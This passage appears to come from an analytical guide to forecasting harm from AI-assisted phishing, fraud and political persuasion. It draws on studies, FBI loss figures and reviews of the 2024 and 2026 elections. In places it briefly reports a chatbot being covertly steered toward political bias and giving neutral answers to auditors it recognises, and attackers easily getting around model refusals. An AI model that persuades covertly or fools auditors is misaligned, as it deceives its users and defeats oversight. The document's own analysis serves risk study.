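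People noticed stronger persuasion much more easily. They rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.28 standard deviations more biased than one that talked about autumn. It was about ten times as persuasive as the covert chatbot, and it raised perceived bias by roughly ten times as much. A company that pushed harder would probably change more minds but also lose more users. That might restrain a company that wants to keep its customers, but not a hacker who had taken over the chatbot for the week before an election.

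Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could catch covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and looking for a political shift in its answers. How long the persuasion lasted would then depend on how often someone checked, and on whether the company or hacker could recognise the auditors and give them neutral answers.

### Attackers adapt, and protection is uneven

Attackers can respond to a new defence by changing the message, the channel or the AI model. If an AI provider closes a fraudster's account, the fraudster can download an open model like the small ones Czybik and colleagues used to write emails. The number of accounts a provider closes is therefore a poor measure of the harm it prevents, which depends on how many of those fraudsters give up or do worse with another model.

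Suppose the attackers in the 12-week example find a way around the defence four weeks after it appears, and the share getting through rises from 10% to 50%. The number of victims after the defence appears then triples, from 640 to 1,920. A forecast should therefore allow for that share to rise again, instead of relying on the defence's results from its first month.

Averages can also hide people with no protection. In Oest and colleagues' data, 8% of visits by recognised customers came from a Samsung browser that, as far as the researchers knew, had no phishing warnings at the time. The typical site lasted less than a day, but some campaigns stayed online for up to nine months, and the largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of victims. A forecast based on typical sites would therefore leave out most of the harm.

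The same problem limits how much a better filter helps. If 90% of people have a filter that stops 97% of phishing emails and the other 10% have none, 12.7% of the emails get through. Improving the filter to 99% lowers this only to 10.9%, because most of the emails that get through go to people without one. Attackers who notice this will target those people more.

Stricter controls on AI models can also hinder legitimate work. Heiding and colleagues found the models' refusals easy to get around, and argue that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. A model that refused every possible phishing request would also refuse to write many ordinary business emails. Bernardi and colleagues likewise argue that limiting a model's knowledge of virology could hinder students and medical researchers as well as terrorists.

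### When defence catches up

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns software flaws that an attacker can exploit only if the defender hasn't found them. Each side finds flaws at random:

> flaws only the attacker knows = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has missed

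When attackers and defenders both invest more in finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect to have 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

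- An attack almost always fails where the defender has full coverage.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every route.
- At lower levels of investment, some routes have gaps that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds on one route, and fails if it fails on all of them.

They doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because interceptors surrounding a ship would hit one another. If it doesn't meet the condition, more missiles on both sides would keep favouring the attacker.

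They leave phishing for future work, but the evidence above suggests how the conditions apply. Staff training doesn't meet the first condition, since about 12% of the hospital system's employees still clicked. An excellent email filter might come close, but it wouldn't cover texts or phone calls. Banks are better placed, because much of the stolen money has to pass through a payment system whichever channel the fraudster used. Defence is therefore more likely to catch up with AI-assisted fraud at the point of payment than in the inbox. Political persuasion has no similar checkpoint. Bernardi and colleagues mention rerunning a manipulated election as a remedy in extreme cases, but this requires strong evidence of manipulation, which a shift of one percentage point might not leave.

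Defenders who could win still have to invest in security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises this objection to applying Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to companies, some of which may spend very little on it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest giving defenders early access to the most capable models, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. But *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that this head start may help little once models approach the best possible performance at a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that tools built to find software flaws for defenders can also help attackers.

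Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice and measures whether it worked. Each step can be delayed because people don't know about the risk, institutions lack money or staff, or countries fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Even a defence that eventually succeeds matters to a one-year forecast only if it starts working within that year.

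## Estimate what changes when many actors use the same method

Even if defenders do nothing, an attack may work differently once many people use it. When thousands of fraudsters start sending AI-written emails at once, they compete for the same victims, people get so many similar messages that they stop reading them, and genuine emails from banks begin to look suspicious. These are general-equilibrium effects, which appear only when enough actors use a method to shift prices, competition, attention or trust.

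A red-team demonstration, like the example of the lone fraudster, shows what happens when only one actor uses a method. A forecaster who raises the number of attempts in a harm chain but leaves the other terms unchanged is still assuming those conditions. Crowding tends to make such a forecast too high. Lost trust can make it too low, because it also hurts people whom no attacker contacted.

### Measuring the effect on bystanders

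A trial of job counselling in France shows how researchers can measure these effects. The government paid private agencies to help young graduates find work. An ordinary trial would compare graduates who got an offer of help with others in the same town. But if a counselled graduate takes a job that one of the others would otherwise have got, the programme looks better than it is.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, avoided this problem by randomising twice. They first randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers in each of 235 areas would get an offer (none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all), then randomly chose which individuals would get one. This let them compare people who got the offer with people in the same area who didn't, and both groups with people in areas where nobody did.

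J-PAL's *Job Placement and Displacement*, a summary from the research network whose members ran the trial, gives the results after eight months. People who got the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than their neighbours. But the neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have it than people in the untouched areas:

> gap between neighbours = gain from the offer + neighbours' loss
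>
> 2.5 points = 0.4 points + 2.1 points

More than four-fifths of the apparent benefit therefore came from the neighbours' loss. The remaining 0.4 points is too small to distinguish from zero, and after 12 months the gap between neighbours had disappeared as well. Where job seekers faced the most competition, the neighbours' loss was 7.7 points.

Red teams could borrow this design by varying how many simulated attackers people face. A company might send one test email a month to staff in some offices and ten to staff in others. If the click rate per email fell from 10% to 4%, ten times as many emails would produce only four times as many clicks. But it would be hard to find places that large numbers of attackers haven't already reached. Crépon and colleagues point out that displacement is hard to detect when it is spread over a large population, and a fraudster can email almost anyone in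 the world.

### When both sides persuade

Political persuasion is the simplest case of crowding, because rivals push in opposite directions:

> net shift = (share side A reaches × its effect) − (share side B reaches × its effect)

Suppose each voter hears from only one side, and each side moves the voters it reaches 5 points in its favor. The net shift is zero if both sides reach the same number of voters, and 1 point toward the side with more reach if they split voters 60 to 40.

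| | Side A | Side B | Net shift towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reach and skill | 50% × 5 | 50% × 5 | 0 |
| A reaches more people | 60% × 5 | 40% × 5 | 1 point |
| A is more persuasive | 50% × 6 | 50% × 4 | 1 point |
| A has both advantages | 60% × 6 | 40% × 4 | 2 points |
| B does nothing | 60% × 5 | 0 | 3 points |

A demonstration with one persuader and no opponent corresponds to the last row, so it overstates the shift in any contest where both sides use the method. It can still be a good guide where only one side has money, a better model or control of a popular chatbot. Secret persuasion is also less likely to be cancelled out, because a campaign can't answer arguments that a chatbot slips into private conversations as it could answer an advert. In a contest for a local judgeship, there may be no opposing campaign.

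Timing can also favor one side. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, participants kept about 40% of the persuasive effect after a month. If the same holds for voters who hear from both sides, a side that persuades them on the eve of the vote would have a 3-point advantage over an equally skilled side that persuaded them a month earlier.

Honest communicators can also use AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that false content is rare compared with reliable content, so AI would have to increase the appeal of false content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance towards misinformation. Simple arithmetic gives roughly the same range. If 1% of what people read is false, a 1% gain for the reliable 99% offsets a 99% gain for the rest, and if 5% is false, the ratio is 19. These ratios are averages, but false news is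 concentrated among a few people, and for someone who gets half of their news from false sources, the ratio is one.

### Phishing as an overfished sea

Fraudsters don't cancel one another out, but they do compete. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, compare phishing to fishing in open waters. All phishers draw on one pool of money, and what one of them steals is no longer there for the others. Victims also become more careful with whatever they have left. Since nobody can fence off the pool, newcomers keep arriving until phishing pays no better than their other options:

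> newcomers stop arriving when total takings ÷ total hours of phishing = cost of an hour's phishing

A phisher's costs include the pay given up by not doing other work. In the model, total takings rise with effort and then fall, because heavy phishing drains the pool faster than it refills. A single gang that controlled all phishing would stop at or before the peak. Competing phishers can go well past it, because each ignores the losses it causes the others.

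For example, suppose phishers would take $40 an hour from an untouched pool, and that this falls by 40 cents for every 1,000 hours they work in a year:

| Cost of an hour's phishing | Hours worked | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 25,000 | $750,000 |
| $20 | 50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $10 | 75,000 | $750,000 |
| $5 | 87,500 | $437,500 |

A tool that makes phishing cheaper moves the market down the table. The total stolen rises at first, then falls once the cost drops below $20. Herley and Florêncio believed that phishing was already past the point where the total peaks, because it cost so little and one survey estimated that 66% of the population had received phishing emails. If they were right, a surge in phishing emails shows that phishers are struggling, and an easier method reduces the total they steal.

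"A Profitless Endeavor: Phishing as Tragedy of the Commons" compares phishing to overfishing and argues that crowding lowers both each phisher's earnings and the total. The claim about each phisher's earnings is more secure than the claim about the total. An overfished sea refills slowly because fish need other fish to breed, but people earn new wages and new users come online however much phishers took last year. With that steady inflow, more phishing would push total losses towards a ceiling instead of back towards zero. The total would fall only if constant attempts also taught people to be careful.

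The evidence on earnings is also weak. Herley and Florêncio estimated that phishers stole $61 million a year in the United States. That is about $540 for each of the 113,000 participants that other researchers had counted in an underground market. They used the median reported loss of $200 because they distrusted the largest claims. Using the mean of $886 would raise the estimate to about $2,400 per participant.

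Their logic is still a useful check on profit estimates for AI phishing. Under the middle assumption in the smaller phishing trial, each email brings in about $1.73. Heiding and colleagues put the cost at about 14 cents: four for the model, one for the web address and nine for a minute of work at Russian wages. At that margin, phishing would pay far better than the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. If anyone could copy the method, newcomers would keep arriving until each email brought in only 14 cents, about a twelfth of the original estimate.

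A forecaster who multiplied $1.73 by the number of emails everyone sent would then overestimate total losses by a factor of 12. But if phishers sent 20 times as many emails, total losses would still be about 60% higher than before the rush.

The adjustment also takes time. Herley and Florêncio cite English privateers of the 1620s, whose unusually high profits lasted about four years, and the Klondike gold rush, which was largely over two years after the news reached Seattle. A one-year forecast might therefore cover only the profitable period. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits may last only until people and companies adapt.

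### Cheaper methods can enlarge the pool

The comparison to an overfished sea is a poor one if AI lets fraudsters reach new victims, as Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argue it does in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. Like Herley, they think the labour of talking people into sending money limited human scammers, so a chatbot that does the talking gives scammers a much larger group of possible victims.

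The phishing trial's cost estimates support part of this argument. At the middle conversion rate, experts who wrote each email by hand would have earned $2 an hour less than in an ordinary Russian job. Few people would do targeted phishing for that pay, so the market was probably far from its peak. In the invented table, AI would move this market from the first row towards the second, where total losses are higher.

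Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, make a similar case about attacks on software:

> value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparing the attack

A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so criminals have mostly concentrated on popular programs. Suppose they expect to make ten cents per user. An attack on the smaller program would bring in $1,000, which isn't worthwhile if preparing it takes $5,000 of an expert's time. If an AI system could do the work for $200, the attack would become worthwhile.

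So far, there is little sign of a rush of newcomers on criminal forums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages and found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill needed to start in cybercrime. It had mainly helped businesses that were already highly automated, such as running social media bots, manipulating search results and some romance scams. They also saw evidence that market saturation and AI providers' safeguards were holding back new kinds of harm.

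*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the forum Dread, found that AI had spread mainly through the small group of users who already produced most of the output. Both studies describe early adoption. Hughes and colleagues also left out organised crime groups, which may have more to gain from automating conversations than hobbyists do.

### Better petitions, same support

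Readers' attention is a shared pool too. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added an AI writing tool, and users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access 11 weeks before Australians did. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, collected 1.5 million petitions and used the delay to estimate the tool's effect:

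> effect of access = change in the countries with the tool − change in Australia

| | Effect of access to the tool |
|---|---|
| Median length | 54 more words, from 110 |
| Reading level | 1.5 school grades higher |
| Similarity between petitions | 23% higher |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 2.5 points lower (95% interval: 6.4 lower to 1.3 higher) |

Independent raters judged petitions from the AI period to be 0.86 standard deviations more persuasive than earlier ones. A forecaster who saw only those ratings would have expected far more support, especially since better-written petitions had done better before the AI tool arrived. After it arrived, good writing was a weaker predictor of success, or even predicted failure. Perhaps good writing had been a sign of a committed author until the tool let anyone write well.

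Corpus and colleagues suggest three explanations but couldn't test which was right. The tool may have polished the wording without adding local knowledge, readers may have suspected AI, or writers may have felt less attached to their petitions and shared them less. Petitions may also compete for signatures. If readers sign only a limited number, improving all the petitions at once wouldn't help any of them get more.

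The study can't show what a large increase in content would do, because the number of people writing petitions did not rise. It also measures the effect across a whole country, where over half of petitions came from the tool, so one person using AI while nobody else did might still have gained an advantage. Better text also differs from a personal conversation with a chatbot, which did raise petition signing in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

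Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that a larger supply of misinformation increases consumption only if people want more false stories than they can already find. But false stories are already plentiful and free, and most people see few. Those who see many tend to seek them out, often because they are strongly partisan or distrust institutions. AI also doesn't give anyone more time to read. If AI increased the number of false posts tenfold, a forecaster should therefore not expect people to read ten times as many.

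Simon, Altay and Mercier rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies and acknowledge that the effects could be worse elsewhere. Their argument also doesn't apply to fraud, because victims don't go looking for scams. In 2023 they set aside the possibility of chatbots befriending people before misleading them, calling it entirely speculative. That is harder to justify now, because in a week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, an AI system persuaded more volunteers to install an app than human partners did.

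### Experiments on denying the truth

Crowding and limited attention make demonstrations overstate harm, but disbelief makes them understate it. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can call it fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. A test of whether people believe a fake will miss this harm, because it comes from people rejecting something true.

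Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians could keep support after a real scandal by falsely claiming that the story was misinformation. In one experiment, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, 44% of people who read about the scandal opposed the politician. After the false denial, this fell to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the opposing party responded to such claims.

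In most cases, the denials had no detectable effect when people saw the scandal on video. This weakens the link to AI, since politicians could call written stories fake long before deepfakes existed. Simon, Altay and Mercier make the same point and argue that partisanship and trust in the politician matter more than the technology. The video result may be out of date, because the paper first appeared in 2024 and viewers who have since seen many realistic AI videos may find a denial easier to believe.

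Evidence from outside the United States is less direct. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a case study of Sudan, argues that general suspicion of deepfakes lets people reject true information they don't like. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes the legal argument that a commander can benefit at the International Criminal Court from claiming that a genuine recording is fake, even if the judges don't believe the claim. For example, prosecutors might have to spend months proving that the recording is real.

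### Costs that rest on theory

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a calculation, in which a denial becomes more credible as people come to think fakes are more common. It also considers digital signatures, which a camera or publisher can attach to a recording to show where it came from. If nobody can forge a signature, a simple version is:

> chance that an unsigned recording is fake = fakes ÷ (fakes + genuine unsigned recordings)

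Take 950 genuine recordings and an invented number of fakes:

| | No genuine recordings signed | 90% of genuine recordings signed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 fakes | 5% | 34% |
| 200 fakes | 17% | 68% |

Signatures protect the recordings that have them, but they make it easier to dismiss a genuine, unsigned video from a bystander's old phone. A forecaster who counted signatures only as a defence would miss this drawback.

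Trust in ordinary messages can fall in the same way. Herley and Florêncio thought that lost trust in email and online shopping mattered more than the money phishers stole, though they didn't estimate its cost. If ten million office workers each spent one more minute a week checking whether messages were genuine, the lost time would cost $260 million a year at $30 an hour. The harm chain leaves this cost out because it counts only successful attacks. The forecaster should add it, and should also lower the success rate if the checks stop some frauds.

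AI can also change what honest publishers choose to produce. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, model a market in which publishers compete with an AI system that combines many sources into a balanced summary. Each publisher has limited space to divide between information that everyone values and information for its own kind of reader. The outcome depends on how reliable the AI is:

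- An unreliable AI changes nothing.
- A moderately reliable AI attracts no readers, but the threat of losing them forces publishers to lower some prices.
- A highly reliable AI draws away the readers who are least well matched to each publisher. Publishers then have less reason to provide information of general interest, and they cater more to the readers who remain.

Liu and Zhu call the last result polarisation, although publishers become more specialised without becoming more extreme. The effect is weaker when more publishers compete. In an extension where the AI learns from what publishers produce, publishers may cut back on general information to make the AI less useful, even before any readers leave.

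This is a mathematical model that Liu and Zhu did not test on real publishers. They cite signs that readers have begun to switch, including a survey in which 10% of consumers worldwide used AI chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. A test of the chatbot alone would record only its balanced answers and miss any change in what publishers write. Until someone measures how publishers respond, a forecaster can list this as a possible harm but has no sound basis for estimating its size.

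## Compare forecasts with recorded fraud and election harm

After the forecast period ends, a forecaster can compare the estimate with recorded losses or votes, but the test is fair only if they chose the outcome, the period and the basis for comparison in advance. A vague forecast such as "AI will make fraud worse" fits almost any year's figures. A more specific forecast, such as "Americans will report losing more than $2 billion in 2027 to frauds that would have failed without AI", could turn out to be wrong, although someone would still have to identify those frauds.

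Many public warnings are too vague to test. In *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024), the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote that AI misinformation would "definitely" affect the election but that nobody knew by how much. His forecast would be correct if even one vote changed, and no record could rule that out.

The forecaster also has to ask whether the records would look different if the harm had happened. Police files leave out frauds that nobody reports, and vote totals don't show why people voted as they did. If the records would look much the same either way, they should hardly change the forecast.

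### The FBI's first figures on AI

In April 2026 the FBI published its first figures on losses to AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2% of all complaints and about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

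The FBI also breaks the losses down by type of crime:

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
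| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |

In business email compromise, criminals hijack or imitate a work email account to get someone to send them money.

The $893 million probably understates fraud involving AI, because many victims never report the crime and many who do can't tell that a machine wrote the messages. The gap between the $632 million in AI-linked investment fraud and the more than $8 billion in all investment fraud could mean that many victims don't realise AI was involved, as the FBI argues, or that most of these fraudsters weren't using it.

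Better evidence comes from Gressel and colleagues, who found that workers in scam compounds used ChatGPT every day. According to the FBI, gangs running such compounds in Southeast Asia commit most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. If AI played a part in at least half of those losses, the true total for losses involving AI was at least four times the FBI's figure.

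The FBI's label may also be too broad, because it covers any complaint that refers to AI. The count could include someone who sent money to a fake company that promised profits from AI trading software, even if the scammers wrote every message without AI.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for losses in which AI played some part, but not for added harm. The compound workers would have robbed many of the same people without ChatGPT's help with the wording:

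> added harm = losses to frauds that used AI × share of those losses that would not have happened without it

Nobody has measured the second term, so the shares below are invented:

| Losses to frauds that used AI | Share that needed AI | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
| $893 million | 10% | $89 million |
| $893 million | 100% | $893 million |
| $7.2 billion | 5% | $360 million |
| $7.2 billion | 50% | $3.6 billion |

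As an estimate of added harm, the FBI figure could therefore be ten times too high or four times too low.

### Losses before and after ChatGPT

A forecaster could avoid relying on what victims noticed by comparing total losses with their earlier trend. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. If losses had kept rising by the same average dollar amount each year, they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025. The actual total was $1.4 billion higher, and someone might attribute the difference to AI.

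But if losses had kept rising by the same percentage each year, they would have reached nearly $40 billion, and by the same reasoning we would conclude that AI had prevented $19 billion of fraud. Neither conclusion is credible, because two years of growth are too few to establish a trend and much else changed after 2022. American fraud also has no comparison group like the Australians in Corpus and colleagues' petition study.

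### A forecast of $40 billion

Tech Brew's *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts* (June 2024) reported one of the best-known forecasts. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023.

Deloitte's projection is about 45 times the FBI's $893 million, but the two figures measure different things. Deloitte scored each of the FBI's 26 types of fraud for its exposure to AI and projected how fast each would grow. Deloitte's starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime in 2023, so the right comparison for 2025 is the $20.9 billion in total reported losses.

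On that basis, the forecast has been fairly accurate so far. Steady growth from $12.3 billion to $40 billion would put losses at $22.2 billion in 2025, 6% more than people reported. But to reach $40 billion, losses would have to grow by 38% in each of the next two years, after growing by 26% in 2025. If the FBI keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish the 2027 figures in spring 2028.

Even if losses reach $40 billion, that won't show that AI was the cause. The forecast implies growth of about 34% a year (Deloitte's own figure is 32%). Reported losses grew faster between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT, averaging 57% a year, so the same forecast could have been made without considering generative AI.

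Deloitte's forecast for email fraud is a more useful test because it is closer to what phishing demonstrations measure. Deloitte estimated that losses to AI email fraud could reach $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopted AI aggressively. Losses to business email compromise were about $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3.0 billion in 2025, so they would have to nearly double in each of the next two years to reach that figure. So far, cheap and convincing AI emails have not produced the rise that this scenario requires.

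Phishing and spoofing losses rose much faster, from $19 million in 2023 to $216 million in 2025, while complaints fell by 36%. Criminals may have become better at choosing victims or at taking money from them. But the FBI assigns each complaint to only one type of crime, so part of the rise could come from how its analysts sorted complaints.

A later Deloitte forecast is much lower, again because it counts different frauds. It covers authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick victims into sending the money themselves:

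| | Deloitte's 2027 forecast | FBI's AI figure for 2025 | Deloitte's 2028 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $40 billion | $893 million | $14.9 billion |
| Starting point | $12.3 billion in 2023 | None, as this was the first count | $8.3 billion in 2024 |
| What it covers | All 26 FBI fraud types | Any FBI complaint that mentions AI | 20 of the 48 FTC fraud types |

Agencies can also report different losses for the same kind of fraud in the same year. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that the FTC put 2025 investment scam losses at $7.9 billion, while the FBI put them at $8.6 billion. A forecaster should name the agency and category in advance to avoid the temptation to choose whichever figure fits best.

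### Warnings about the 2024 elections

Election forecasts are harder to test because people don't file complaints after being persuaded. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes a 2023 warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". According to Tech Policy Press, the European Commission's Věra Jourová compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could change how people vote.

Simon and Altay found little sign of this in the national elections of 2023 and 2024. They collected several counts of how much misinformation involved AI:

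| Place | What researchers or fact-checkers counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation in one tracking project | about 6% |
| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | under 1% |
| Worldwide | 1,695 checks by the organisation Logically Facts | 1.35% |

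They also cite the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, which found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. It found no evidence that these had meaningfully affected the results.

Such counts give a fake that reached ten million people the same weight as one that reached a thousand. They are still good evidence against a flood of AI fakes, because fact-checkers in so many countries would probably have noticed if AI had produced most election misinformation.

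In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case in a database of AI use in that year's elections. In 39 of the 78, nobody was trying to deceive. For example, a candidate with laryngitis used a copy of his own voice to speak to voters. Each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. The researchers conclude that political misinformation isn't mainly an AI problem.

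One of the best-known fakes was a phone message in a copy of Joe Biden's voice, which reached up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire and discouraged them from voting. Its creator said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have recorded it instead. That reduces the harm AI added, but not to zero, because someone who will spend $1 on a prank may not spend $300 on an impersonator. The saving also matters more to someone making thousands of fakes than to someone making one.

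### How big an effect could anyone have seen?

Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces, such as gaps between polls and results. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

A rough calculation supports this. As in the earlier referendum example, suppose the final margin typically differs from the polls by about 4 points, and that in one election the two match exactly. That match is 23 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it moved the margin by 10 points, but only 1.03 times as likely as if it moved the margin by 1 point. Researchers would need about 96 elections to reach odds of 20 to 1 against a 1-point effect, and they would have to know which side AI had helped in each.

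Comparing polls with the election result could miss even a large effect. If AI had changed people's minds over several months, they would have told pollsters their new views, and the polls would have matched the result. The comparison can reveal only late changes or those that polls miss for some other reason.

Slovakia's 2023 election shows that even a late change in a race is hard to interpret. Two days before the vote, a fake recording began to spread in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss election fraud. The pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay point to distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling, which could explain both the recording's popularity and the result. Researchers can't observe the same election without the recording, so they can't be sure whether it changed the result.

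### What counts of viral fakes leave out

Some critics accept that fakes didn't decide the 2024 elections but think the reviews missed other harms. Daniel Schiff, who worked on the liar's dividend experiments, told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed to stir up hostility between parties and reinforce misleading views of candidates. A fake can do this even if everyone who sees it has already decided how to vote.

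False claims that real evidence is fake can also do harm. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral claim that real photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were AI-generated. A count of deepfakes would not include the loss of trust in genuine evidence, which Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly leave out.

A chatbot's ordinary answers may also mislead people. The think tank FDD (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini roughly 180 questions about three international conflicts and told them to cite their sources. It found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of the responses. FDD's definition is broad enough to include the broadcaster Al Jazeera, so the figure is not the share of answers that were false. The questions also weren't about elections. But Hendrix (2026) notes that millions of people now look up election information with chatbots, and a slanted answer seen by one person never goes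 viral.

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp et al., 2025) concludes from interviews in Taiwan and India that deceptive deepfakes were rare because political consultants, influencers and other creators kept their use of AI obvious or flattering to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. The reviews by Simon, Kapoor and Narayanan had instead stressed the quality and cost of fakes and the difficulty of distributing them.

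Cheaper fakes won't change much if distribution is the main obstacle, but if creators are mainly afraid of the consequences, deceptive use could rise quickly once they see rivals getting away with it.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Researchers rarely know when a propaganda operation started using AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, could date the change at one Russian-backed site because its operators forgot to delete notes that the model had left in the articles. The site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet and, until 20 September 2023, mostly copied articles word for word from other outlets. After that, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant.

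Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared the two periods:

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output, relative to the busier period before AI | 1 | 2.4 |
| Variety of topics within articles (entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Average score for mentioning guns, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Average score for mentioning crime, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

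Entropy is higher when an article's content is spread over more topics. The site could cover more subjects because the model could translate Russian state media and slant mainstream American news. In a survey experiment, articles from the AI period were still as persuasive as earlier ones.

In the harm chain, the number of attempts therefore rose while the effect per reader stayed about the same. A demonstration could have accurately shown that the AI articles were no more persuasive than the originals, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that AI wouldn't help the site.

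Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people read the extra articles, so the harm may not have risen by a factor of 2.4. They think most of the articles were there to make the site look like a genuine newspaper. The site's most successful stories were carefully invented. For example, tens of thousands of people on social media repeated its claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. AI may have helped mainly by making the source of such stories look respectable, and a count of viral deepfakes would not measure that effect.

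Wack and colleagues had no similar site without AI to compare against, so they can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. Output had been unusually low for two months before the switch. The researchers compared the AI period with the busier months before that, so the 2.4 figure is more cautious than a simple before-and-after comparison. They also studied only one operation, which made careless mistakes, and more careful operators may have used AI differently.

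### The 2026 midterms

By the November 2026 US midterms, campaigns were using AI much more openly. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that spending on these adverts was more than 3,000 times as high as in the 2024 elections, and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of them. The ratio is so large because the 2024 figure was at most about $62,000. If some AI adverts went unidentified in 2024, the true increase would be smaller.

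The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political adverts, published running totals during the campaign. The May and September figures come from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

| 2026 | AI adverts identified | Spending on them |
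|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | at least $137 million |

The group found the adverts through news reports, disclaimers and its own checks, and it says the totals are too low because AI is often hard to spot. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI videos carried no disclosure. But the totals include the full cost of showing any advert that AI generated or enhanced, so an advert with an AI-generated background is counted in the same way as one with a fabricated speech.

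AI adverts were also a small part of the campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) reports that advertisers backing the two parties spent $463 million on Senate adverts in the two weeks to 11 October alone, about two and a half times the $187 million for AI adverts.

Spending and the number of adverts don't show how many votes changed. Calculations based on Chen and colleagues' study put the cost of winning a vote through adverts between $1 and $100, depending on how much of the measured effect persists outside a survey. At those costs, $187 million would win between 1.9 million and 187 million votes, and the higher figure is more than Americans cast in a midterm. The money would win no votes if the effect is zero, as in Kalla and Broockman's average for campaign contact in general elections.

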